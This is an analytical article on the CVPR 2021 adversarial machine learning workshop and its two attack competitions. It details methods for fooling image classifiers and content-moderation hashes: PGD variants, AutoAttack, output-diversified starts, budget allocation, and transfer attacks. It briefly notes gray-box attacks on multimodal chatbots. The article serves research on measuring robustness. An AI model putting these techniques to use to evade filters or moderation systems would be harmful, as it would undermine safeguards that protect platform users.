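# The CVPR 2021 Workshop and Competitions on Adversarial Machine Learning Co-organised by Alibaba Security

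## The workshop, its organisers and the problem it addressed

On 19 June 2021 the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the main annual meetings in its field, hosted a one-day online workshop on attacks against image-recognition systems. Alibaba Security, the Chinese technology group's security arm, ran two accompanying competitions with Tsinghua University and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign on Tianchi, Alibaba's platform for data-science contests. The event's web page, CVPR's *Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems* (2021), advertised a competition on "adversarial attacks and defenses", but both contests accepted only attacks on models supplied by the organisers.

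Entrants in the first track wrote programs to attack defended models whose inner workings they could inspect. In the second track, they had to alter photographs to fool models they could not inspect, while keeping what the photographs showed recognisable to people.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers make them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of spammers, who could alter an image so that a social network's spam detector lets it through.

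Most research limits how much an attacker may change any pixel value. This limit is called the perturbation budget, or ε. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. This kind of limit is an L∞ bound, which restricts the size of the largest change but not the number of pixels changed.

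How much an attacker can do within the budget depends on their access to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute the model's gradients, which show whether slightly raising each pixel's value would increase or decrease the model's error. Without that access, an attacker can build the image using their own models and then try it on the target. These transfer attacks succeed because different models tend to share mistakes. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of adversarial examples that transfer at between a few per cent and almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. Attackers improve their odds by using several models at once, since an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool another.

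The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small move many times:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\right)\right\}$$

Here x is the original image, x_t the altered image after t steps, y the true label, and J the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each pixel value. PGD uses only the sign of that slope and moves the value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. This is gradient ascent, although PGD stands for "projected gradient descent". Clip then keeps each value within ε of the original. The first x_t is a random point within that limit, and according to Kurakin and colleagues this random start is the only difference between PGD and an older attack, the basic iterative method.

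*On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space* (Mangla, Singh and colleagues, 2020) trained models against PGD with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. With these settings, a pixel value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 107 and the gradient there is +0.003, the attack adds 2, because it uses only the gradient's sign. The result, 109, is 9 above the original, so clipping brings it back to 108. If the gradient were negative, the value would drop to 105 and need no clipping. The attack updates every other value in the image in the same way at the same time.

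A picture from CIFAR-10, one of the two image sets in the competitions, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 values. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 pictures in ten classes. The other set, ImageNet, consists of larger photographs. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, the report on the second track, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) used the version with 1,000 classes.

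The best-established defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. This can make the model less accurate on unaltered images. In Mangla and colleagues' tests, a network with PGD adversarial training labelled 85.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 94.5% for the same network with ordinary training. The protection also tends to be specific to the kind of change used in training. Kurakin and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist changes within an L∞ bound may still fail on a large alteration to the background, even if a person could still easily recognise the image. The second track focused on this weakness.

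The first track addressed the difficulty of measuring how well a defence works. Researchers usually report a defence's robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Weak attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, so this figure is only an upper limit. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021) note in the white-box track's report, *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*, that most published defences soon failed against stronger attacks or attacks adapted to them. Some had made the gradient useless to an attacker without moving the boundary between classes, a fault known as gradient masking.

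An earlier contest, which Google Brain ran for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, illustrates how large the gap can be. Kurakin and colleagues report that the winning defence classified 95.3% of images correctly on average across all the attacks entered, but only 11.8% under the attack that worked best against it. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, came 24th. The ranking by average score was therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, which is a fair argument for a contest devoted to finding stronger attacks.

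Stronger attacks could not, however, reveal that two defences had been compared under different training settings. In the talk *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, the Tsinghua researcher Tianyu Pang discussed three papers that disagreed on whether PGD adversarial training or a variant called TRADES gave the more robust model. TRADES was more robust when both methods had the same weight decay, a routine training setting that keeps a network's parameters small. It was less robust in the one paper that gave the two methods different values.

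### Organisers, prizes and the Challengers Program

Six faculty members organised the workshop: Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley; Bo Li of the University of Illinois; Jun Zhu and Hang Su of Tsinghua; and Hui Xue and Yuan He of Alibaba Group. Two of the student organisers, Yinpeng Dong and Qi-An Fu of Tsinghua, were first and second authors on the white-box track's report.

Su advertised the event on a mailing list for vision scientists on 2 March 2021. Registration for the competitions had opened on 15 January and submissions on 22 January, with a deadline of 31 March. Su's message, *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K* (2021), promised a total prize pool of $100,000. First place paid $20,000, second $10,000, third $5,000, fourth to sixth $3,000 each, and seventh to tenth $2,000 each. These prizes add up to $52,000, which roughly matches the promised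 total only if each track paid out on this scale. The best workshop paper earned $1,500, and "creative teams" could win a boxed medal from Alibaba's 20th anniversary.

The top 20 teams also got what Su called a "green channel", a fast track for students applying for jobs through Alibaba Security's campus recruitment. The company was hiring security researchers, so access to these students may have been as valuable to it as the competition results.

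Alibaba called the contest the sixth round of its AI Security Challengers Program. A slide that appears three times in Pang's talk gives a reason for taking that round to CVPR. Its first line announces the round and the $100,000 in cash. The second, translated from the Chinese, reads: "Borrow a top conference's momentum to elevate and expand, raising the Challengers' influence." "Challengers" could mean the entrants or the programme itself, but on either reading the conference is a source of prestige. One slide in one researcher's deck is weak evidence of company policy, though it is consistent with the recruitment offer. Alibaba could have wanted both prestige and recruits and still had a scientific motive.

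### The workshop day and its papers

Song opened the workshop on Zoom at 08:40 Pacific time. Seven invited talks followed, by Yisen Wang, Nicolas Papernot, Zico Kolter, Lujo Bauer, Ce Zhang, Una-May O'Reilly and Ding Zhao. Su's call in March had also listed Lihi Zelnik, Alina Oprea and Trevor Darrell as speakers. The competition winners had 45 minutes late in the afternoon to present their methods.

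CVPR lists 21 papers for the day, including one that won the best-paper award and four labelled "distinguished". Each was at most four pages long before references and appendices. The organisers kept the papers out of the official conference proceedings, although a similar CVPR workshop the year before, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Computer Vision* (2020), had included its papers. Authors can usually still submit work left out of the proceedings to a journal or a larger conference, and the best paper later appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition Letters*.

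Mangla and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad wrote that paper. It starts from mixup, which blends two images pixel by pixel, blends their labels in the same proportion, and trains a classifier on the result. An equal blend of a cat and a truck looks like a double exposure. The researchers asked whether blending images in a more meaningful space than pixels would make a classifier more robust. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and can rebuild an image from a code. Their method, VarMixup, blends the codes of two images, decodes the blend and trains the classifier on the decoded image.

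They tested VarMixup on copies of the standard image sets with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, frost and compression, at five levels of severity. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-34 network scored 69.3% with ordinary training, 74.7% with mixup and 82.6% with VarMixup. Accuracy on clean images fell from 95.5% with mixup to 93.9% with VarMixup. On CIFAR-100, the gain over mixup was much smaller, at less than half a percentage point. VarMixup is a slightly odd winner for this workshop, because blur and frost are not deliberate attacks. They did find that it roughly halves a measure of how sharply the loss curves around each image, which other researchers have linked to resistance against attacks, but the paper's main accuracy tables include no attacks.

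*Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (Evtimov, Howes and colleagues, 2020), another of the award winners, studied attackers with partial knowledge of a model. The researchers observe that attackers are usually assumed to have either full access to the model or access only to its inputs and outputs, but that real systems seldom match either case. For example, a company may build a private classifier around a public component such as an off-the-shelf object detector. They call this partial knowledge "gray box" and asked how much it helps an attacker against models that read images and text together. They tested this on Hateful Memes, a collection of captioned images in which picture and words jointly decide whether the message is hateful.

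They used PGD on the images and counted only memes that a model had classified correctly before the attack. Random noise flipped the classification of 5 to 8% of those, and attacks with full access to the model flipped 98%. In the gray-box tests, attackers who knew the training data and could train a stand-in model flipped 44%, and attackers who had only the public object detector flipped 45%. Those who had neither and attacked a set of ordinary public image classifiers flipped 12 to 17%. Changing only the text, through typos, emojis or odd fonts, flipped at most about 30%. Changing image and text together flipped 73% for the most vulnerable model. The classifiers were fairly unreliable even before the attacks, labelling only 60 to 70% of the memes correctly. The object detector result still matters in practice, because reusing a public component gave outsiders nearly half the success rate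 of attackers with full access.

The category has lasted. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, applies it to chatbots that accept images, where an attacker may hold the open-source vision component and know nothing about the language model behind it. <br>

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* points out that such systems often combine reusable open-source modules with proprietary ones. Evtimov and colleagues had described the same situation for meme classifiers.

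Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, who helped write the meme paper, also presented work on image hashing. A perceptual hash reduces an image to a short string of bits, which platforms compare to find copies of banned pictures. In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020), they examined whether an attacker could invisibly alter an image so that its hash exactly matched that of an unrelated image. If an attacker got the altered image onto a platform's list of banned content, the platform would also flag the unrelated, harmless one.

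The attack again uses gradient descent, searching for the smallest change to the source image that makes the two hashes match. The last step of a hash turns numbers into zeros and ones, which leaves no useful gradient, so the attack replaces that step with a smooth curve during the search. When the attackers had full knowledge of the hash, the attack produced exact matches for 94 to 100% of image pairs across nine 256-bit hashes, some built on neural networks and some on simple fixed arithmetic. Such matches occurred by accident in at most 0.2% of cases.

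Partial knowledge was often enough here too. If two images become identical at an early step, such as resizing, all later steps give matching results, and the attacker need not know what those steps are. Attacks rarely transferred between neural and arithmetic hashes, so the authors recommend using one of each. This is sensible but less secure than it sounds, because their transfer tests optimised each image against one kind of hash and then tried it on the other, whereas a real attacker would target both together.

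### Two claims to be first

Su's call described the first track as the world's first online white-box attack competition on standard benchmarks, such as ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and the second as the first online attack competition with no limit on the size of the change.

The NIPS 2017 contest is consistent with both claims. Its attackers could not see or query the target models, and its perturbation budgets ran from 4/255 to 16/255. It also had a track for defences. A Tsinghua team won all three tracks in 2017, and three of its members, Yinpeng Dong, Tianyu Pang and Jun Zhu, later co-wrote the reports on both 2021 tracks.

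The less famous Robust Vision Benchmark is a closer precedent for the white-box competition. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, write that it opened in August 2017, tested submitted models against submitted attacks, and let those attacks read the models' gradients. They list it among the "related competitions" that preceded their own. Su's claim can still stand in a narrow form, since a benchmark with no closing date is arguably not a competition in the usual sense and Su's wording also specifies the two image sets. But people had already been able to take part in open online white-box attacks for more than three years.

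The claim about unlimited changes is weaker, because "no limit on the scale of perturbation", taken literally, also described the Adversarial Vision Challenge, held in 2018. The organisers of that contest based the task on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced set with 200 classes, and collected the test images themselves. Attackers could send a model up to 1,000 queries per image and saw only its final decision. No rule capped the size of a change, but attackers scored better the smaller their changes were, measured as L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences over all pixels). Alibaba's second track also penalised visible damage, but it used automatic measures of image similarity and, in the final round, human raters, whom the 2018 contest did not use.

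Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) had already proposed a similar contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Attackers would have complete access to the defending models and could submit any image that human judges unanimously identified as a bird or as a bicycle. A defence would lose if it made a single confident mistake, and one that survived for 90 days would win a large prize. Had it gone ahead, the contest would have been unrestricted long before Alibaba's, and it would have anticipated Alibaba's white-box contest in everything except the choice of images.

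The two-sided contest seems never to have started. Brown and Olsson (2018) announced the challenge in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* and said that this contest would start only once defenders had beaten a fixed set of attacks in a warm-up. An entry of December 2019 by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on all of them. The project's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, still describes the organisers as checking that entry and "preparing to launch" the full version. A directory listing for the same repository, Open Philanthropy's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, dates the last change to the code to 17 September 2020, four months before registration opened for Alibaba's competitions.

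## The white-box track: attacking defended models

### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

An attack can fail on an image because the model is robust there or because the attack missed an adversarial example. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) showed how much an attack can miss. The defence that had won the NIPS 2017 contest, which passes each image through a cleaning network before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet against attacks computed on the classifier alone. PGD run through both networks together, with a budget of only 2/255, reduced accuracy to zero. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model held up much better. It kept 47% accuracy against PGD, and only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not an attack that uses no gradients.

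Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, blamed the failure of so many defences largely on the difficulty of testing them, and offered guidelines. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could get the test wrong. They wanted a test that nobody had to tune by hand, and they identified two causes of failure in PGD itself. One is its fixed step size. The other is its usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient is

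$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Here the z are the logits, the model's raw scores for each class, and the p are the probabilities computed from them. If the model gives the true class y a probability close to 1, every coefficient in the formula is close to 0, and so is the gradient that PGD follows. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 would produce this effect without changing any of the model's predictions. On one CIFAR-10 defence, an improved PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.67%, although the true figure was at most 40.22%.

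Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts a success if any of them works. Two are versions of PGD that shrink their own step size, one with cross-entropy and the other with a new loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The denominator is the gap between the largest logit and the third-largest, so any rescaling of the logits cancels out. Of the other two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and Square Attack searches at random without gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 points. The robust accuracy of a defence called feature scattering fell from a reported 60.6% to 36.64%. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed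 Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench by then listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences.

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, worked on the starting point instead. Attackers usually run PGD several times on each image, with a new random start for each run, or restart. Random changes to the pixels barely move the logits, however, so the restarts look much alike to the model. Output-diversified initialisation (ODI) draws a random direction w in the space of logits, with one number between −1 and 1 for each class, and takes a couple of gradient steps that push the logits that way:

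$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_k + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, w^{\top} f(x_k)\right)\right\}$$

Here f(x) stands for the logits and η for the step size. PGD then starts from the resulting point. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, ODI raised the average distance between the logits of different starting points from 0.38 to 6.41. With the same amount of computation, it reduced an adversarially trained model's accuracy to 44.45%, compared with 46.06% under ordinary PGD. A longer version reduced accuracy to 44.00% with 3,000 gradient steps per image, while an earlier attack had needed 180,000 to reach 44.03%.

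### Rules and score

Entrants submitted source code, which the organisers ran on ARES, Tsinghua's software platform for testing robustness. As Dong and colleagues describe it, the contest had three stages. In the first, each entry faced 15 adversarially trained models, 13 for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, with 1,000 images from each set. The best 100 teams went on to face another 15 models, which the organisers kept secret so that nobody could tailor an attack to them. The best 20 then met the same secret models again with 10,000 images from each set. (The published list of secret models does not quite add up to 15, since one entry stands for three networks. The calculations below use the stated 15.)

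The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. An attack could use the models' logits and the gradients computed from them, but nothing else inside the models. It had to average fewer than 100 gradient computations and 200 forward passes (runs of the model on one image) per image. Each gradient computation also counted as a forward pass. The whole evaluation had to finish within three hours on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. A plain PGD attack with 100 steps took less than two hours.

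AutoAttack as published needed too much computation to enter. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reported in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* that it used about 1,170 gradient computations and 4,710 forward passes per image against one of the first-stage defences.

The score is the average share of images that the models misclassify:

$$\mathrm{Score}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{M_i \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x_j, y_j) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}\left(M_i(A(x_j)) \neq y_j\right)$$

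A is the attack, 𝓜 the set of models and 𝓓 the set of labelled images. The term in bold equals 1 when model M_i misclassifies the altered image and 0 otherwise. The organisers multiplied the result by 100, so the winning score of 51.104 means that the models' average robust accuracy was 48.896%. Mistakes a model would make without any attack also count. If a model labels 85% of unaltered images correctly, every entrant's misclassification rate on that model is at least about 15%.

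Each model carries equal weight, so an ImageNet model contributes one fifteenth of the score. Fooling one of them on an additional 15% of the images would raise an attack's overall score by one point. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how well attacks work on CIFAR-10.

### A close finish

The contest drew 1,681 teams and more than 2,500 submissions. Dong and colleagues counted about 100 high-quality attacks among them. The top six scored as follows.

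| Team | Final | Stage 2 | Stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| green hand | 51.104 | 50.93 | 52.53 |
| UM-SIAT | 50.961 | 50.65 | 52.39 |
| S3L | 50.955 | 50.56 | 52.13 |
| BorderLine | 50.895 | 50.69 | 52.40 |
| Kanra | 50.888 | 50.65 | 52.18 |
| BalaBala2020 | 50.887 | 50.55 | 51.89 |

First and sixth place are 0.217 points apart. Second and third are separated by 0.006 points, or about 9 of the final's 150,000 model-image pairs. Random starting points alone could produce a difference that small. When Tashiro and colleagues repeated an ODI attack on one CIFAR-10 model, the model's accuracy varied by about 0.02 points. Averaging over 15 models would reduce that variation to about 0.005 points. Green hand's lead of 0.143 points is much larger, and the team also led in both earlier stages. The order of the other five teams is less certain, and BorderLine finished fourth after having the second-best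 score of the six in both earlier stages.

Further down the rankings, the differences were larger. In *CVPR Competition 6 Summary*, c0ldstudy describes finishing 38th with a score of 47.11, after a first attempt with the older C&W attack had scored 41.76. Some leading teams had posted their methods on the competition forum, and most combined ODI with the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack. c0ldstudy guessed that the top entries differed mainly in their settings and a few tricks. The six published methods partly support this, since at least five used ODI or a variant of it.

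### Better starting points

ODI chooses its direction at random, and two of the leading teams looked for better directions. Green hand, from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, favoured directions that had already worked. Liu and colleagues, who include the team's members, explain the idea in a later paper. They attacked 11 defences with ODI and recorded the directions that succeeded. On some models, as one would expect, these directions tended to lower the logit of the true class and raise that of the wrong class the model eventually chose. On others they tended to raise the logit of the true class, which the researchers thought might be a sign of gradient masking. Because an attacker cannot know in advance which pattern a secret model will follow, their method begins with one round of random directions, then biases later restarts towards the pattern that succeeded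 on that model.

BorderLine's Jiadong Lin and Chuanbiao Song objected that a random direction may not resemble any output the model would give for a real picture. They picked another image at random and used its logits as the target. They took two gradient steps to increase the cosine similarity between the original image's logits and the target, then ran 18 steps of PGD. For example, the first two steps might move the logits of a cat picture towards those of a particular truck picture.

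BorderLine also published first-stage scores for successive versions of its attack, which make it possible to see where the points came from.

| Version | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18 | |
| with ODI | 51.76 | 5.58 |
| with a new target class at each restart | 52.09 | 0.33 |
| with momentum, which carries over part of earlier gradients | 52.23 | 0.14 |
| with real-image targets in place of ODI | 52.40 | 0.17 |

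Initialisation accounts for 5.75 of the 6.22 points gained, nearly all of it from ODI, which was already public. The team's own invention added 0.17 points, equivalent to about 26 of the 15,000 model-image pairs in the first stage.

BorderLine's gain from replacing PGD with ODI may be partly due to a weak PGD baseline. Liu and colleagues later compared the two methods with the same loss, the same step sizes and 100 attack steps per image. On seven of the eight first-stage defences in their table, ODI lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 points more than PGD did. The exception was feature scattering, where accuracy was 54.63% under PGD and 42.91% under ODI. These differences are too small to produce an average gain of 5.58 unless the defences missing from the table were unusually sensitive to the starting point. BorderLine's plain PGD may have lacked other refinements, such as decreasing step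 sizes or a better loss.

*Adversarial examples attack based on random warm restart mechanism and improved Nesterov momentum* (Li, 2021), by another entrant, reports similarly uneven gains. Under the competition's limits on passes, Li's attack fooled the 13 first-stage CIFAR-10 models on 46.3% of images on average, compared with 42.4% for PGD. Nearly half of that gain came from two models whose robustness PGD had badly overestimated, one of them feature scattering.

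### A loss that keeps its gradient

UM-SIAT, a team of Yunrui Yu from the University of Macau and Xitong Gao from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, concentrated on the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy. They took their loss from an attack called LAFEAT, which Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *Piercing Through Adversarial Defenses with Latent Features*, had just published. It divides all the logits by the gap between the true class and its strongest rival before computing the cross-entropy:

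$$L(z,y) = \mathrm{CE}\left(\frac{z}{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i},\; y\right)$$

Suppose a model gives three classes logits of 30, 10 and 0, with the true class first. The probability of the true class is only about two parts in a billion below 1, a difference that rounding can easily erase. Dividing the logits by 20, the gap between the true class and its strongest rival, gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and lowers the true class's probability to about 63%. The predicted class is the same, but the loss now has a usable gradient.

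The team also used a targeted form of the loss, which pulls the image towards one chosen wrong class. This worked better on some models than on others, so their program first tested each model with a short untargeted attack, followed by attacks aimed at three likely wrong classes. If accuracy fell sharply during the targeted attacks, the program classed the model as "non-robust" and divided the remaining steps among nine target classes. Otherwise it used them all on the untargeted loss. The organisers had asked for attacks that were not specific to each model. The program fitted that request because it chose its own strategy, which also meant it could handle secret models.

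Two other teams mixed losses. Kanra alternated between raising the highest logit among the wrong classes and lowering the true class's logit, then switched to the difference between the two logits. For each restart, BalaBala2020 chose between that difference and the loss from AutoAttack.

### Spending the budget where it pays

The limit of 100 gradient computations was an average, so a team could use fewer on one image and more on another. S3L tried PGD on the models and estimated that it succeeded easily on about 50% of images and almost never on about 40%. The remaining 10% had adversarial examples that took many steps to find, and S3L called these "the key to compete with other teams".

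As a rough illustration, if each easy image takes 10 gradient computations and each hopeless one takes 5 before the attacker gives up, together they use an average of 7 per image across the whole set. That leaves 930 for each image in the decisive tenth, compared with 100 if every image got an equal share.

To identify hopeless images with little computation, S3L ran a five-step screening attack with twice the permitted budget, 2ε, and then clipped the change back to ε. If an image resisted even the doubled budget, S3L dropped it. If the attack succeeded, the clipped change sometimes still fooled the model, and the image needed no further attack. The team acknowledged that five steps cannot prove that an image is safe, but put the rate of wrongly dropped images at about 1 in 10,000.

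Green hand judged difficulty by the loss. At each restart the team dropped images whose loss was still low and gave the others more steps, from 10 in the early restarts to 60 in the later ones. With 17 restarts, an image that stayed in to the end needed at least 170 steps and probably several hundred, so the attack had to drop many others to stay within the allowed average. Within each restart the step size began at 8/255 and shrank along a cosine curve. Dong and colleagues give the smallest step as one hundredth of the largest in their description of the method but one thousandth in their list of settings, so anyone reproducing the winning entry would have to test both.

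Kanra kept its restarts very short, with two steps of ODI and four of gradient ascent, so that it could run many. Only the most promising results went on to a longer attack, which received a fifth of the budget. A high loss after four steps is an imperfect sign of eventual success. Longer restarts would have made the selection more reliable but reduced their number, and the team chose the balance by experiment.

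BalaBala2020 also stopped work on an image as soon as an attack succeeded, but it used the saved computation on the images where the model was hardest to fool. Green hand and S3L gave up on many of those images, and both finished ahead of BalaBala2020. This fits S3L's estimate that about 40% of images are nearly hopeless, but the entries differed in too many other ways to show that giving up was the better strategy. BalaBala2020 also used one method that required no gradient computation. It added up the changes that had fooled the model on other images and tried the total on new ones, since some changes work on many images.

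### What the design left out

On the workshop's web page, CVPR said the track aimed to find the models' "worst-case robustness". Several rules conflicted with that aim.

The organisers used only adversarially trained models, which they considered the strongest defences available. Such models also give the same answer every time and have gradients that an attacker can compute, which made comparisons clean. But this choice left out defences that add randomness or alter the image before classifying it, so a high score in the competition is little evidence that an attack would work on them. Tests of such defences have often been unreliable. In seven of nine tests on randomised defences, Croce and Hein found robust accuracy more than 10 points below the published figure.

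The restriction to logits also made the contest narrower than the term "white-box" suggests, because an attacker who has a model can read its hidden layers too. The full LAFEAT attack trains small classifiers on those layers and uses their gradients. With it, Yu and colleagues matched the best result on a public leaderboard for attacks on one well-known defence, so the restriction probably weakened UM-SIAT's attack. S3L noted that the restriction also ruled out verification software, which can sometimes prove that an image has no adversarial example within the budget. One reason to accept such a restriction, given by Liu and colleagues, is that LAFEAT needs new training for every defence, often with data that an outsider cannot get.

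The limit on computation kept the evaluation practical and stopped teams from winning simply by using more restarts. It also rewarded efficiency, so a slow attack could lose even if it would eventually have fooled the models on more images. The limit's effect on measured robustness depends on the defence. On a model trained with adversarial weight perturbation, one of the stronger first-stage defences, Liu and colleagues found 60.23% accuracy after an ODI attack with 100 steps per image and 60.04% after AutoAttack. On feature scattering, the ODI attack left 42.91% and AutoAttack 36.62%. An attack within the competition's limits could therefore nearly match AutoAttack on one defence and still overstate the robustness of another by about six points. The winning entry's 48.896% is an upper limit on the models' average robustness, and it probably overstates robustness most for the defences on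 which PGD had done worst.

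## The unrestricted track: fooling unseen ImageNet models

### Three stages, each with new images

Teams in the second track altered photographs on their own computers and submitted the results. Chen and colleagues had chosen 15,000 photographs, 15 from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and divided them equally among three stages. They included only photographs that the target models classified correctly, so an unaltered photograph scored zero, unlike in the white-box track.

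Teams used the first 5,000 images to develop their attacks. The second stage lasted only seven days and used another 5,000 images and different target models. The ten teams with the best scores went through to the final, along with ten lower-ranked teams that experts picked without knowing the teams' names. Chen and colleagues say in one passage that these ten were picked from 11th to 30th place, and in another from 11th to 50th. Finalists submitted their code, and the organisers ran it on 5,000 images that no team had seen.

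The first-stage targets were EfficientNet-B5, ResNeXt101-32×8d and Inception-V4, three networks with quite different designs. The second stage used the larger EfficientNet-L2, ResNeSt269 and ViT-Large. ViT-Large is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. In both stages the organisers padded and blurred each image before classifying it. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens fine noise, and padding shifts the picture within the frame, which can disrupt noise that depends on exact positions. Chen and colleagues do not name the targets in the final or explain how they combined the results from three models into one success rate.

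Teams had to rely on transfer attacks. They had no access to the target models, so they could not compute gradients through them. In the early stages they received a single score for 5,000 images at once, which was far too little feedback to guide changes to individual pixels, and in the final they received no feedback.

### The machine score

In the first two stages a formula combined the attack success rate (ASR) with two automatic measures of image quality:

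$$\mathrm{Score} = 100 \times \mathrm{ASR} \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{\min(\mathrm{FID},\,200)}{200}} \times \sqrt{1 - 2\,(L - 0.2)}$$

The organisers used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to test whether the altered images looked natural. A neural network turns each image into a list of features, and FID measures how much the statistics of those features differ between the set of original images and the set of altered ones.

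L is the LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) value, with anything below 0.2 counted as 0.2 and anything above 0.7 counted as 0.7. LPIPS compares each altered image with its original by passing both through the VGG network and adding up the differences between their features at several layers. The organisers included it mainly to stop teams from submitting photographs from the internet, which might fool the models and look natural without being altered versions of the test images.

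An attack with an ASR of 0.8, an FID of 20 and an LPIPS of 0.3 scores about 67.9. The FID term is √0.9, or about 0.949, and the LPIPS term is √0.8, or about 0.894, so the score is 100 × 0.8 × 0.949 × 0.894. With an LPIPS of 0.2, the attack would score 75.9. Reducing LPIPS further would not raise the score, since the formula treats every value below 0.2 as 0.2. An LPIPS of 0.7 or an FID of 200 gives a score of zero, however many images fool the models.

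### The human score

People judged the final. Five annotators compared each altered image with its original and decided by majority vote whether it still meant the same thing, a looser rule than the unanimity that Brown and colleagues had proposed in 2018. Five people also marked its quality on a five-point scale. Only images that fooled the target counted:

$$\mathrm{Final} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i \in H} m_i\, q_i$$

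H is the set of altered images that fooled the target model. For each image i in that set, m_i is 1 if the image kept its meaning and 0 otherwise, and q_i is its average quality mark. An image that fooled the target, kept its meaning and received marks of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 would earn 3.4/5, or 0.68 points. The maximum score for a team was 5,000.

Chen and colleagues print the quality scale in reverse. On their list, 1 means that the altered image is "basically consistent" with the original, and 5 means that people can barely identify the object. If the organisers had put those marks into the formula, the worst images would have scored five times as high as the best, so they must have reversed the scale when scoring. The winning team's paper, *Towards Transferable Adversarial Perturbations with Minimum Norm* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021), supports this, because it treats the mark as a reward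 that falls as the change to the image grows.

### Results

| Team | Final | Stage II score | Stage II ASR (%) | Stage I score | Stage I ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 2,210 | 74.93 | 82.76 | 81.98 | 86.96 |
| GoodAdv | 2,114 | 57.32 | 76.04 | 42.40 | 46.08 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 1,861 | 63.31 | 76.6 | 84.69 | 92.78 |
| Advers | 1,816 | 66.27 | 80.0 | 87.80 | 95.14 |
| fangzheng00 | 1,805 | 56.37 | 80.0 | 71.17 | 78.26 |

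AdvRandom's score of 2,210 is 44% of the possible 5,000. Three teams give larger totals in their own descriptions: 10,567.8 for GoodAdv, 9,081.6 for Advers and 9,026.2 for fangzheng00. These are the same results before dividing by five.

Sources disagree on the number of entrants. Liu, Zhang and Zhang report 1,559 teams, and Advers's paper, *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Gradient Refining* (2021), reports 1,558. Chen and colleagues count 3,007 submissions from "around one hundred teams". The larger figures probably include every team that registered and the smaller one only those that submitted images, though none of the three sources confirms this.

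People marked images down much more than the formula had. In stage II, the two image measures lowered AdvRandom's score to only 9% below its ASR. In the final, people gave its successful images an average of 2.85 out of 5, a loss of 43%. Differences in appearance that had hardly mattered in the early stages could now decide the ranking, and Advers, which had led AdvRandom in stage I, finished fourth.

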